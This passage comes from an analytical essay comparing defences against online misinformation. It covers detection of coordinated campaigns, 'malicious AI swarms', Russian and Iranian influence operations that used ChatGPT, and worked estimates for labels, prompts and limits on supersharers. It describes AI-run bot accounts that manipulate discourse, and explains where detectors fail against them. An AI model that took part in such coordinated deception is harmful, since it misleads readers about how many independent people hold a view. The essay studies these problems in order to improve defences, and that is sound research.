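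Comparing meaning worked better. The researchers used a program that converts each message into a list of numbers, so that messages with similar meanings have similar numbers even if one is in English and the other in Russian. They counted the matching pairs of messages between two channels and adjusted for how much each channel posted:

strength of link = matching pairs ÷ √(posts by first channel × posts by second channel)

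Two channels with 100 posts each and 20 matches have a link of 0.20, while two news channels with 1,000 posts each and 50 matches have a link of 0.05. Without the adjustment for the number of posts, large news channels covering the same events would look more suspicious than a small campaign.

This method ranked the members of high-volume campaigns above ordinary channels almost perfectly. But in the hardest low-volume case, a threshold that caught 80% of the campaign's channels also flagged 16.6% of ordinary ones. With 10 campaign channels and 195 ordinary ones, it would correctly flag 8 and wrongly flag about 32, so only about 20% of the flagged channels would belong to the campaign.

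The detector's mistakes in that case were also uneven across political groups. It wrongly flagged 30% of channels devoted to alternative views of geopolitics and 27% of those aligned with Iran and its allies, but 2% of Palestinian and Arab channels and none of the Israeli ones. Some groups were very small, so the exact percentages are unreliable. But it seems clear that these mistakes happened because channels that relay the same sources resemble each other even when nobody coordinates them. A rule against coordination can therefore affect political groups unequally, as can a rule against sharing misinformation.

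### AI swarms

In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Science, January 2026), Schroeder, Cha and colleagues warn of a more capable kind of campaign, the malicious AI swarm. In a swarm, many AI-controlled accounts keep lasting identities and memories, pursue a shared goal while varying what they post, and adapt to people's reactions with little human supervision.

The paper's authors include Pennycook and Rand from one side of the psychologists' dispute and Van Bavel and van der Linden from the other. They can agree about swarms without settling that dispute, because a swarm could make one operator's opinion look like the independent views of many people, which could influence someone who is neither careless nor partisan.

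Suppose a reader thinks a rumour has a 20% chance of being true, or odds of 1 to 4. Ten strangers then say they have heard that it is true, and the reader considers each report 1.5 times as likely if the rumour is true as if it is false. If the reports are independent, the reader should multiply the odds by 1.5 ten times, which raises the probability to about 94%. If one operator controls all ten accounts, the ten reports count as one, and the probability should rise only to 27%. A reader who mistakes these accounts for ten independent people will still arrive at 94%, without making any error in reasoning.

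A swarm could also do this with opinions, or with true stories chosen to mislead, and a claim checker would find nothing false. Schroeder and colleagues therefore want platforms to monitor activity continuously for coordination that is unlikely to arise by chance, with public audits of the detectors. This would spare platforms from deciding what is true, although the researchers add that professional fact-checkers have proved remarkably accurate and consistent. Schroeder and colleagues also propose letting users choose to see labels on posts that probably come from a swarm, and strengthening proof of identity while still allowing anonymous posting.

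Schroeder and colleagues acknowledge that real grassroots movements can also produce sudden bursts of similar posts, and that attackers will adapt. Much of their paper describes what AI swarms might do, and past campaigns give some reason to doubt their effects. During the Russian Internet Research Agency's operation on Twitter in 2016, 1% of users saw 70% of its content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues argue that AI could remove the limits on cost and speed that such human-run operations faced.

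Researchers have few known swarms to study, so the paper recommends testing detectors on simulated ones. TeleTwin shows that this is difficult. Antonakaki and Ioannidis also built a simulated Telegram in which language models ran both the ordinary channels and the campaign, and every detector failed there. The simulated ordinary channels resembled each other about 40 times as much as real ones did, so the campaign no longer stood out.

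In the simulation, some ordinary channels saw the campaign's claims and repeated them in their own words, and the detector flagged several of those channels as members of the campaign. A real platform that suspended every flagged account could punish people whom the campaign had deceived.

### The Russian and Iranian operations on ChatGPT

Influence operations still mix AI with older methods. On 8 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had banned accounts linked to Russian and Iranian influence campaigns (The Record, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*). The Russian operators had set up a fake research centre in Latin America and hired local people who apparently didn't know whom they were working for. They used ChatGPT to forge documents that they presented as leaks, and some of the resulting claims spread widely enough that officials denied them.

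The Iranian operators invented seven journalists. About a dozen outlets published or republished nearly 100 articles under these names. The operators also posted AI-written comments on social media, which seem to have attracted little attention.

A detector that scanned social media for AI-written text would have been most likely to find the comments, apparently the least successful part of either campaign. It might have flagged some of the Iranian articles, since they were probably long enough to analyse, but it would also have flagged many articles by real journalists who use AI. The forged leaks were harmful because they were forgeries, and a fact-checker could investigate them without knowing who or what wrote them. Software that looks for coordinated accounts might have linked the seven journalists, but it would have had little evidence to use where real local staff did the work.

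Jackson and Hendrix (2026), in *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work*, describe research on Storm-1516, a Russian campaign that spread invented stories about the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky. The researchers followed the stories from social media into Google searches, and argue that Russian operations now try mainly to change what people talk about, rather than to persuade them. An official denial can help them do this by drawing more attention to the claim. Jackson and Hendrix also mention that X has taken down a network of 200,000 accounts, so platforms can act against whole networks at once.

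Unlike the platforms, OpenAI could examine how the operators used ChatGPT. This supports Goldstein and colleagues' view that platforms need AI developers' help to trace a campaign's text. But OpenAI can examine activity only on its own services. If propagandists run an open-weight model on their own computers, no AI company can see what they ask it to write.

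## What each account predicts about the three defences

### Exposure and the chance of sharing

None of the trials described so far compared authorship detection, claim checking and amplifier profiling with one another. It is still possible to compare them on paper, by treating the spread of false content as a sum over users. If user 1 sees E₁ false posts in a month and shares each with probability p₁, and so on for n users, the expected number of false shares is

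S = E₁p₁ + E₂p₂ + … + Eₙpₙ

Someone who sees 200 false posts and shares 1% of them adds 2 shares to the total, while someone who sees 2,000 and shares 20% adds 400.

Removing AI-written posts lowers E, the number of false posts people see, but does not change p. A fact-check label lowers p for the labelled post, and the platform can also lower E by showing that post to fewer people. Amplifier profiling identifies users for whom E × p is large, but it changes neither E nor p unless the platform then acts on those users.

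The psychologists disagree about what determines p. Suppose a person considers a false post's accuracy with probability a, and believes the post with probability b if they do. They share it with probability s if they believe it or never considered its accuracy, and with probability k if they have judged it false. Then

p = s − a(1 − b)(s − k)

The product a(1 − b) is the chance that the person recognises the falsehood, and s − k is how much recognising it puts them off sharing it. On the inattention account, a is low. On the motivated reasoning account, b is high for posts that favour the person's side. On the preference account, k is almost as high as s.

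The table applies the formula to three invented users, all with s = 50% and a = 20%. The prompt raises a to 40%. The label makes everyone consider accuracy and halves b. The limit blocks half of each user's shares.

| User | b | k | No measure | Prompt | Label | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inattentive | 10% | 0% | 41.0% | 32.0% | 2.5% | 20.5% |
| Believes through motivated reasoning | 90% | 0% | 49.0% | 48.0% | 22.5% | 24.5% |
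| Shares knowingly | 10% | 45% | 49.1% | 48.2% | 45.3% | 24.6% |

The prompt works only on the inattentive user. It has the same tiny effect on the user who believes the falsehood and the user who doesn't mind sharing it, so we can't use its failure to tell them apart. A label can distinguish them if the believer trusts it. Real labels are much less effective than this hypothetical one, and reduced willingness to share by only about a quarter in the pooled experiments.

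### Predictions for each defence

The next table extends this reasoning to all three defences, and splits profiling into finding heavy sharers and changing what they do.

| Who is sharing | Removing AI-written posts | Labelling false claims | Finding heavy sharers by past posts | Prompting them | Limiting their shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inattentive people | Works, because they share whatever else is in the feed | Works | Works | Works briefly | Works |
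| People who believe through motivated reasoning | Works partly, because they also believe similar human-written claims | Works if they trust the label | Works | Does little | Works |
| People who share knowingly | Works partly, because they look for substitutes | Does little, unless the label embarrasses them | Works | Does little | Works, unless they open more accounts |
| Automated accounts | Works if the detector recognises the text | Warns human readers only | Works until the operator replaces them | Does nothing | Works on each account |

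No account of sharing gives a special reason to look for AI-written text. Careless people overlook accuracy and partisans want a useful story, whoever wrote the post. An "AI-generated" label could lower b if readers took it to mean the post was false, but such labels had no detectable effect on belief or on intentions to share. Authorship detection therefore has to work by lowering E, and how far it can do so depends on how many false posts AI writes.

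The accounts disagree most about prompts and labels. They agree about limits, which don't depend on what a person thinks or wants.

### Finding amplifiers and changing them

Past behaviour can identify heavy sharers whichever account of sharing is correct, because carelessness and party loyalty both tend to last longer than a month. *Identifying and characterizing superspreaders of low-credibility content on Twitter* found that 10 Twitter accounts originated over 34% of the low-credibility content in the eight months after the researchers identified them. A thousand accounts, or 0.25% of the total, originated more than 70%.

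Such lists go out of date, so a platform would have to keep updating its list. In *If It Looks Like a User*, Verdolotti, Nogara and colleagues (2026) returned to the Italian tweets about COVID-19 vaccines and followed the five accounts that their best methods ranked highest. These accounts were behind roughly 65% of low-credibility reshares a day later but only about 40% after 120 days.

Prompts will work on only some of the users a platform finds. For the rest, Baribi-Bartov and colleagues suggest limiting retweets. In their data, a limit of 50 a day would have affected 88% of supersharers and fewer than 1% of ordinary users. It would have blocked 42% of the supersharers' fake news, but also 46% of everything else they shared. A limit of 200 a day would have affected far fewer people and blocked only 12.5% of the supersharers' fake news.

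Automated accounts can't forget about accuracy or feel loyal to a party, although the people who run them may have strong motives. Karami, Kordzadeh and Harn (2026), in *Deterrence Effects of Social Media Interventions on Health Misinformation Dissemination*, studied a decade of Twitter's removals, visibility reductions and warnings. Most of these measures affected bots for years, but they may not have deterred humans. The researchers attribute the effects on bots to deterrence, since bot operators can also fear punishment. A simpler explanation for part of the result is that suspending a bot removes it.

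### A thousand false shares

Suppose users share false posts 1,000 times in a month, and supersharers account for 800 of those shares. The table compares what each defence might prevent.

| Defence | Measured inputs | Assumed inputs | False shares prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing AI-written posts | None | AI writes 10% of the posts shared, and the detector catches 70% of those | 70 |
| Accuracy prompts | Sharing falls by 2.6% to 6.3% | The prompts work equally well on everyone | 26 to 63 |
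| Crowd notes at their 2023 speed | Total reposts fall by 11.6% | Notes appear on 30% of false posts | 35 |
| Immediate labels | Reposts fall by 25% to 34% | Labels appear on 30% of false posts | 75 to 102 |
| Limits on predicted supersharers | Supersharers post 80% of links to fake-news sites | The platform finds the users behind 60% of that volume and halves their output | 240 |

The last figure is 800 × 0.6 × 0.5. The 60% is slightly lower than the percentages of later fake news that past behaviour predicted in the Twitter studies. The 50% reduction is somewhat larger than the 42% that a limit of 50 retweets a day would have blocked.

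The estimate for prompts is generous because the 2.6% comes from a single hour on Facebook, and the 6.3% from Twitter users who saw at least one prompt. Both figures also come only from people who had recently shared misinformation. Among the Twitter users, Lin and colleagues found no strong evidence that the effect depended on how much a user had shared. But if supersharers ignored the prompts, prompts could affect only the other 200 shares and would prevent just 5 to 13 of them. The psychologists' dispute therefore greatly affects the value of prompts without affecting that of limits.

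The 30% for labels is also generous. In *The Synthetic Media Shift*, Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos (2026) examined misleading images and videos on X for which volunteers had proposed notes. Raters agreed on at least one note for 28% to 36% of the posts, depending on the type of content, and sometimes they agreed that a note was unhelpful. Many other false posts never receive a proposed note. Slow labelling and low coverage hold claim checking back. Immediate labels on every false post would prevent 250 to 340 shares, more than the limit would.

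Removing AI-written posts would match the limit when

700 × (AI's share of false shares) = 240

which gives about 34%. Above that, detection would prevent more. The break-even point moves a long way if the inputs change. Supersharers post 80% of links to fake-news sites, but probably a smaller proportion of all falsehoods. If they were responsible for half, the limit would prevent 150 shares and detection would overtake it at 21%. If the detector caught only 30% of AI-written posts, as is quite possible for short ones, the original break-even point would rise to 80%.

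AI's share of false text seems to be well below any of these figures, though nobody has measured it reliably. It is higher for pictures. Chrysidis and colleagues classified 16.3% of the misleading images and 12.8% of the misleading videos as AI-generated, and the number was rising. But the detectors they tested became worse at recognising AI images as image generators improved. If the same happens with text, detectors could catch a smaller proportion of AI text while AI's share of false posts rises, which would delay the point at which detection overtakes the limit.

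So far the comparison ignores the fact that one share can lead to others. If each share leads to R more on average, a single post eventually produces

1 ÷ (1 − R)

shares, counting the original. With R = 0.8, that is 5. A prompt that makes everyone 6.3% less likely to share lowers R to about 0.75 and the total to 4, so a 6.3% change in behaviour cuts spread by 20%. On this assumption prompts would prevent 94 to 201 of the 1,000 shares, and a limit that lowered R by 24% would prevent about 490. Removing AI-written posts would still prevent 70, because that figure already includes every later share of the removed posts. The break-even point would then be 70%.

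### When users replace what a platform removes

An inattentive person who no longer sees a false story will probably share whatever takes its place, which is usually harmless. A committed partisan may look for another story with the same message. The preference and motivated reasoning accounts therefore both predict more substitution than the inattention account does.

Verdolotti and colleagues estimated substitution with a simulation based on 819,952 posts and reshares by 74,234 people. In each of 30 networks of 50,000 simulated users, they banned the five highest-ranked users on day 186 and let the rest carry on for 120 days. They compared the results with those of the usual method, in which researchers delete the banned users' activity from a finished record and assume that nobody else reacts.

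| How they chose the five users | Fall in low-quality content if nobody reacts | Fall when others can react | Reduction lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-aware h-index | 7.5 points | 5.9 points | 21% |
| Random forest | 7.4 points | 6.6 points | 12% |

If limits on supersharers lost the same proportion of their effect, they would prevent 190 to 211 shares instead of 240, and the break-even point would fall to between 27% and 30%. The simulated users reshared other poor content that reached their feeds but did not search for it, so determined people might replace more of the lost shares. The simulation also left out new accounts, which a banned user could open within minutes.

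Restricted users can also react. *Friction Interventions to Curb the Spread of Misinformation on Social Media* notes that when Facebook reduces the reach of repeat offenders, they can make up for it by posting more and gaining followers. A cap on the number of shares prevents this, but they could still divide their posts between several accounts.

### Accurate posts lost along the way

The defences also differ in how much accurate content they block. Suppose the 1,000 false shares are among 100,000 in total, and AI writes 10% of both the accurate and the false posts. A detector that catches 70% of AI-written posts and wrongly flags 1% of human-written ones would remove about 7,800 accurate shares, most of them written by AI. That is roughly 100 accurate shares for every false one it removes.

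The limit would do less damage. If one in 16 of the supersharers' posts contains a falsehood, as the small samples from 2020 suggest, then blocking 240 false shares would also block 3,600 accurate ones. The limit would affect very few people, but the platform would have chosen some of them wrongly. Limiting everyone would avoid that choice, but would also restrict many people who share a lot of reputable news.

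*Identifying and characterizing superspreaders of low-credibility content on Twitter* found that the h-index and a count of total reshares identified the worst accounts about equally well. But the accounts with the most reshares also posted more harmless material, so restricting them would block more of it. The h-index is therefore the better way for a platform to rank users, although some propagandists may post harmless material to disguise themselves.

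Prompts don't block posts, and a post labelled by mistake stays readable, so platforms can use prompts and labels much more freely than blocking, even if each prevents fewer false shares.

### Simulations of combined measures

Platforms don't have to choose a single defence. Bak-Coleman, Kennedy and colleagues (2022), in *Combining interventions to reduce the spread of viral misinformation*, simulated several together, using 10.5 million posts from 454 surges of misinformation during the 2020 US election. Their model predicts the number of posts about a story in each five-minute period from the story's visibility, v:

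expected posts = exp(α + βv)

new v = old v × decay + log(total followers of the accounts that just posted)

Here α sets the background level of discussion and β measures how strongly visibility leads to more posts. The decay term makes a story fade as people lose interest. The researchers fitted these values to each surge, then reran that surge in the model with different measures in place.

| Measure | Reduction in posts | 89% interval |
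|---|---|---|
| Prompt that cuts everyone's sharing by 5% | 15.2% | 3% to 24.3% |
| Prompt that cuts everyone's sharing by 10% | 26.4% | 18.1% to 33.5% |
| Removing all posts about the story after 30 minutes | 93.8% | 92.9% to 94.4% |
| Removing all posts about the story after four hours | 55.6% | 50.7% to 59.2% |
| Cutting visibility by 10% after four hours | 45.3% | 39.4% to 49.8% |
| Banning verified accounts after three false stories | 12.7% | 2.3% to 23% |
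| Modest combination | 53.3% | 48.2% to 58.2% |
| Aggressive combination | 63.0% | 58.4% to 66.9% |

The modest combination reduces the visibility of 5% of content and removes a fifth of that content. It also includes a 10% prompt, the bans Twitter had already imposed by early 2021, and a three-strikes rule for verified accounts and those with over 100,000 followers. None of these measures requires knowing whether AI wrote a post.

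The results for prompts are close to those from the simpler formula with R = 0.8, which gives 17% for a 5% prompt and 29% for a 10% one. The 5% prompt is closer to what the field trials found. The model applies the prompt equally to everyone, which amounts to assuming that supersharers are as inattentive as other people.

Cutting visibility by 10% is a much stronger measure than it sounds, because v is a sum of logarithms. The cut is roughly equivalent to reducing an audience of a million followers to 250,000. For Twitter's existing bans, the paper gives a 30% reduction with an interval of 10.2% to 22.7%. The estimate falls outside the interval, so one of them must be wrong.

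Newer simulations also favour combinations, but they are less closely tied to real data. *Simulating Strategies for Defense Against Brand-Targeted Online Disinformation* (2026) used 1,000 simulated users and several network structures to study false stories about companies. A hybrid strategy cut total sharing from 0.775 to 0.181, while prebunking alone cut it only to 0.743. Each condition had five runs, so the paper treats the results as evidence of the direction of the effects but not as a reliable estimate of their size.

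*Friction Interventions to Curb the Spread of Misinformation on Social Media* reports a simulation in which obstacles to sharing reduced the number of posts without improving their average quality. Quality rose only when some users learned from the obstacle to choose better posts. With perfect learning, blocking a tenth of attempts to reshare raised average quality by more than a third, and blocking more did not raise it further. This fits the formula for p, because an obstacle reduces all sharing equally unless it also makes people consider accuracy.

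The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a simulation in which language models played the users. Publicly labelling posts with accuracy scores and blocking particular influencers both reduced the spread of misinformation, especially in networks where a few accounts had most of the connections. Encouraging users to comment did not reduce it significantly. Language models imitate people poorly, so this is weak evidence about what real users would do.

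### Could AI campaigns do without human amplifiers?

All this assumes that people do most of the sharing. If a campaign could run thousands of convincing accounts by itself, limiting a few human supersharers would achieve little.

Campaigns of this kind already exist. A New York Times investigation found that groups in China, Iran and Israel had used open-source AI to run thousands of autonomous bots on social media, according to The Jerusalem Post's summary, *NYT: State-backed, private groups used AI agents to manipulate online discourse* (2026).

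Running bot accounts is easier than getting people to read them. If 10,000 bots are followed only by one another, they can share a story endlessly without anyone seeing it. To reach people, they need human followers, a ranking algorithm that promotes their posts, or journalists who repeat their claims. Ten thousand bots with five human followers each have about the same potential audience as one person with 50,000 followers.

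The Russian and Iranian operations that OpenAI exposed in October 2026 suggest that this audience is still hard to build. According to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), the campaigns that placed stories in established media seem to have reached more people than those that relied on fake social media accounts. The Russian operators used ChatGPT mostly to write reports for their superiors. Antoniuk (2026) reported for The Record that much of what their fake research centre published was original work by unsuspecting local staff. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* (2026) describes a Russia-linked operation that used ChatGPT to build a convincing research institute, whose posts also reached few people.

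These campaigns were detected, and more successful ones may have escaped notice. In *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, DiResta (2026) accepts that AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign influence campaigns, but considers it an open question whether the campaigns change public opinion.

Some campaigns use "cyborg propaganda", in which real people agree to post messages that a central organiser writes with AI. *Puppets or partners?* (2026) points out that the text costs almost nothing, while recruiting people to post it remains expensive. An authorship detector might flag these posts, but real people chose to publish them from their own accounts. Limits on sharing would still restrict the most active participants, although a campaign with enough volunteers could keep each one below the limit.

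AI content may also depend less on resharing. Chrysidis and colleagues found that AI-made images and videos were over-represented among the most popular misleading posts, but they owed their popularity more to likes, and less to reposts and replies, than real images with false captions did. If a platform shows well-liked posts to more people, such content could spread widely without anyone resharing it.

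Suppose instead that bots make 400 of the 1,000 false shares in the worked example and post only AI-written text, while AI writes 10% of the other 600, which people share. AI would then account for 460 false shares, and a detector that caught 70% of them would prevent 322. If supersharers made 80% of the human shares, limiting them as before would prevent only 144. Detection would be clearly better, provided that real people saw the bots' posts. A platform would probably do better still by looking for the bot accounts, since suspending one also stops its future posts.
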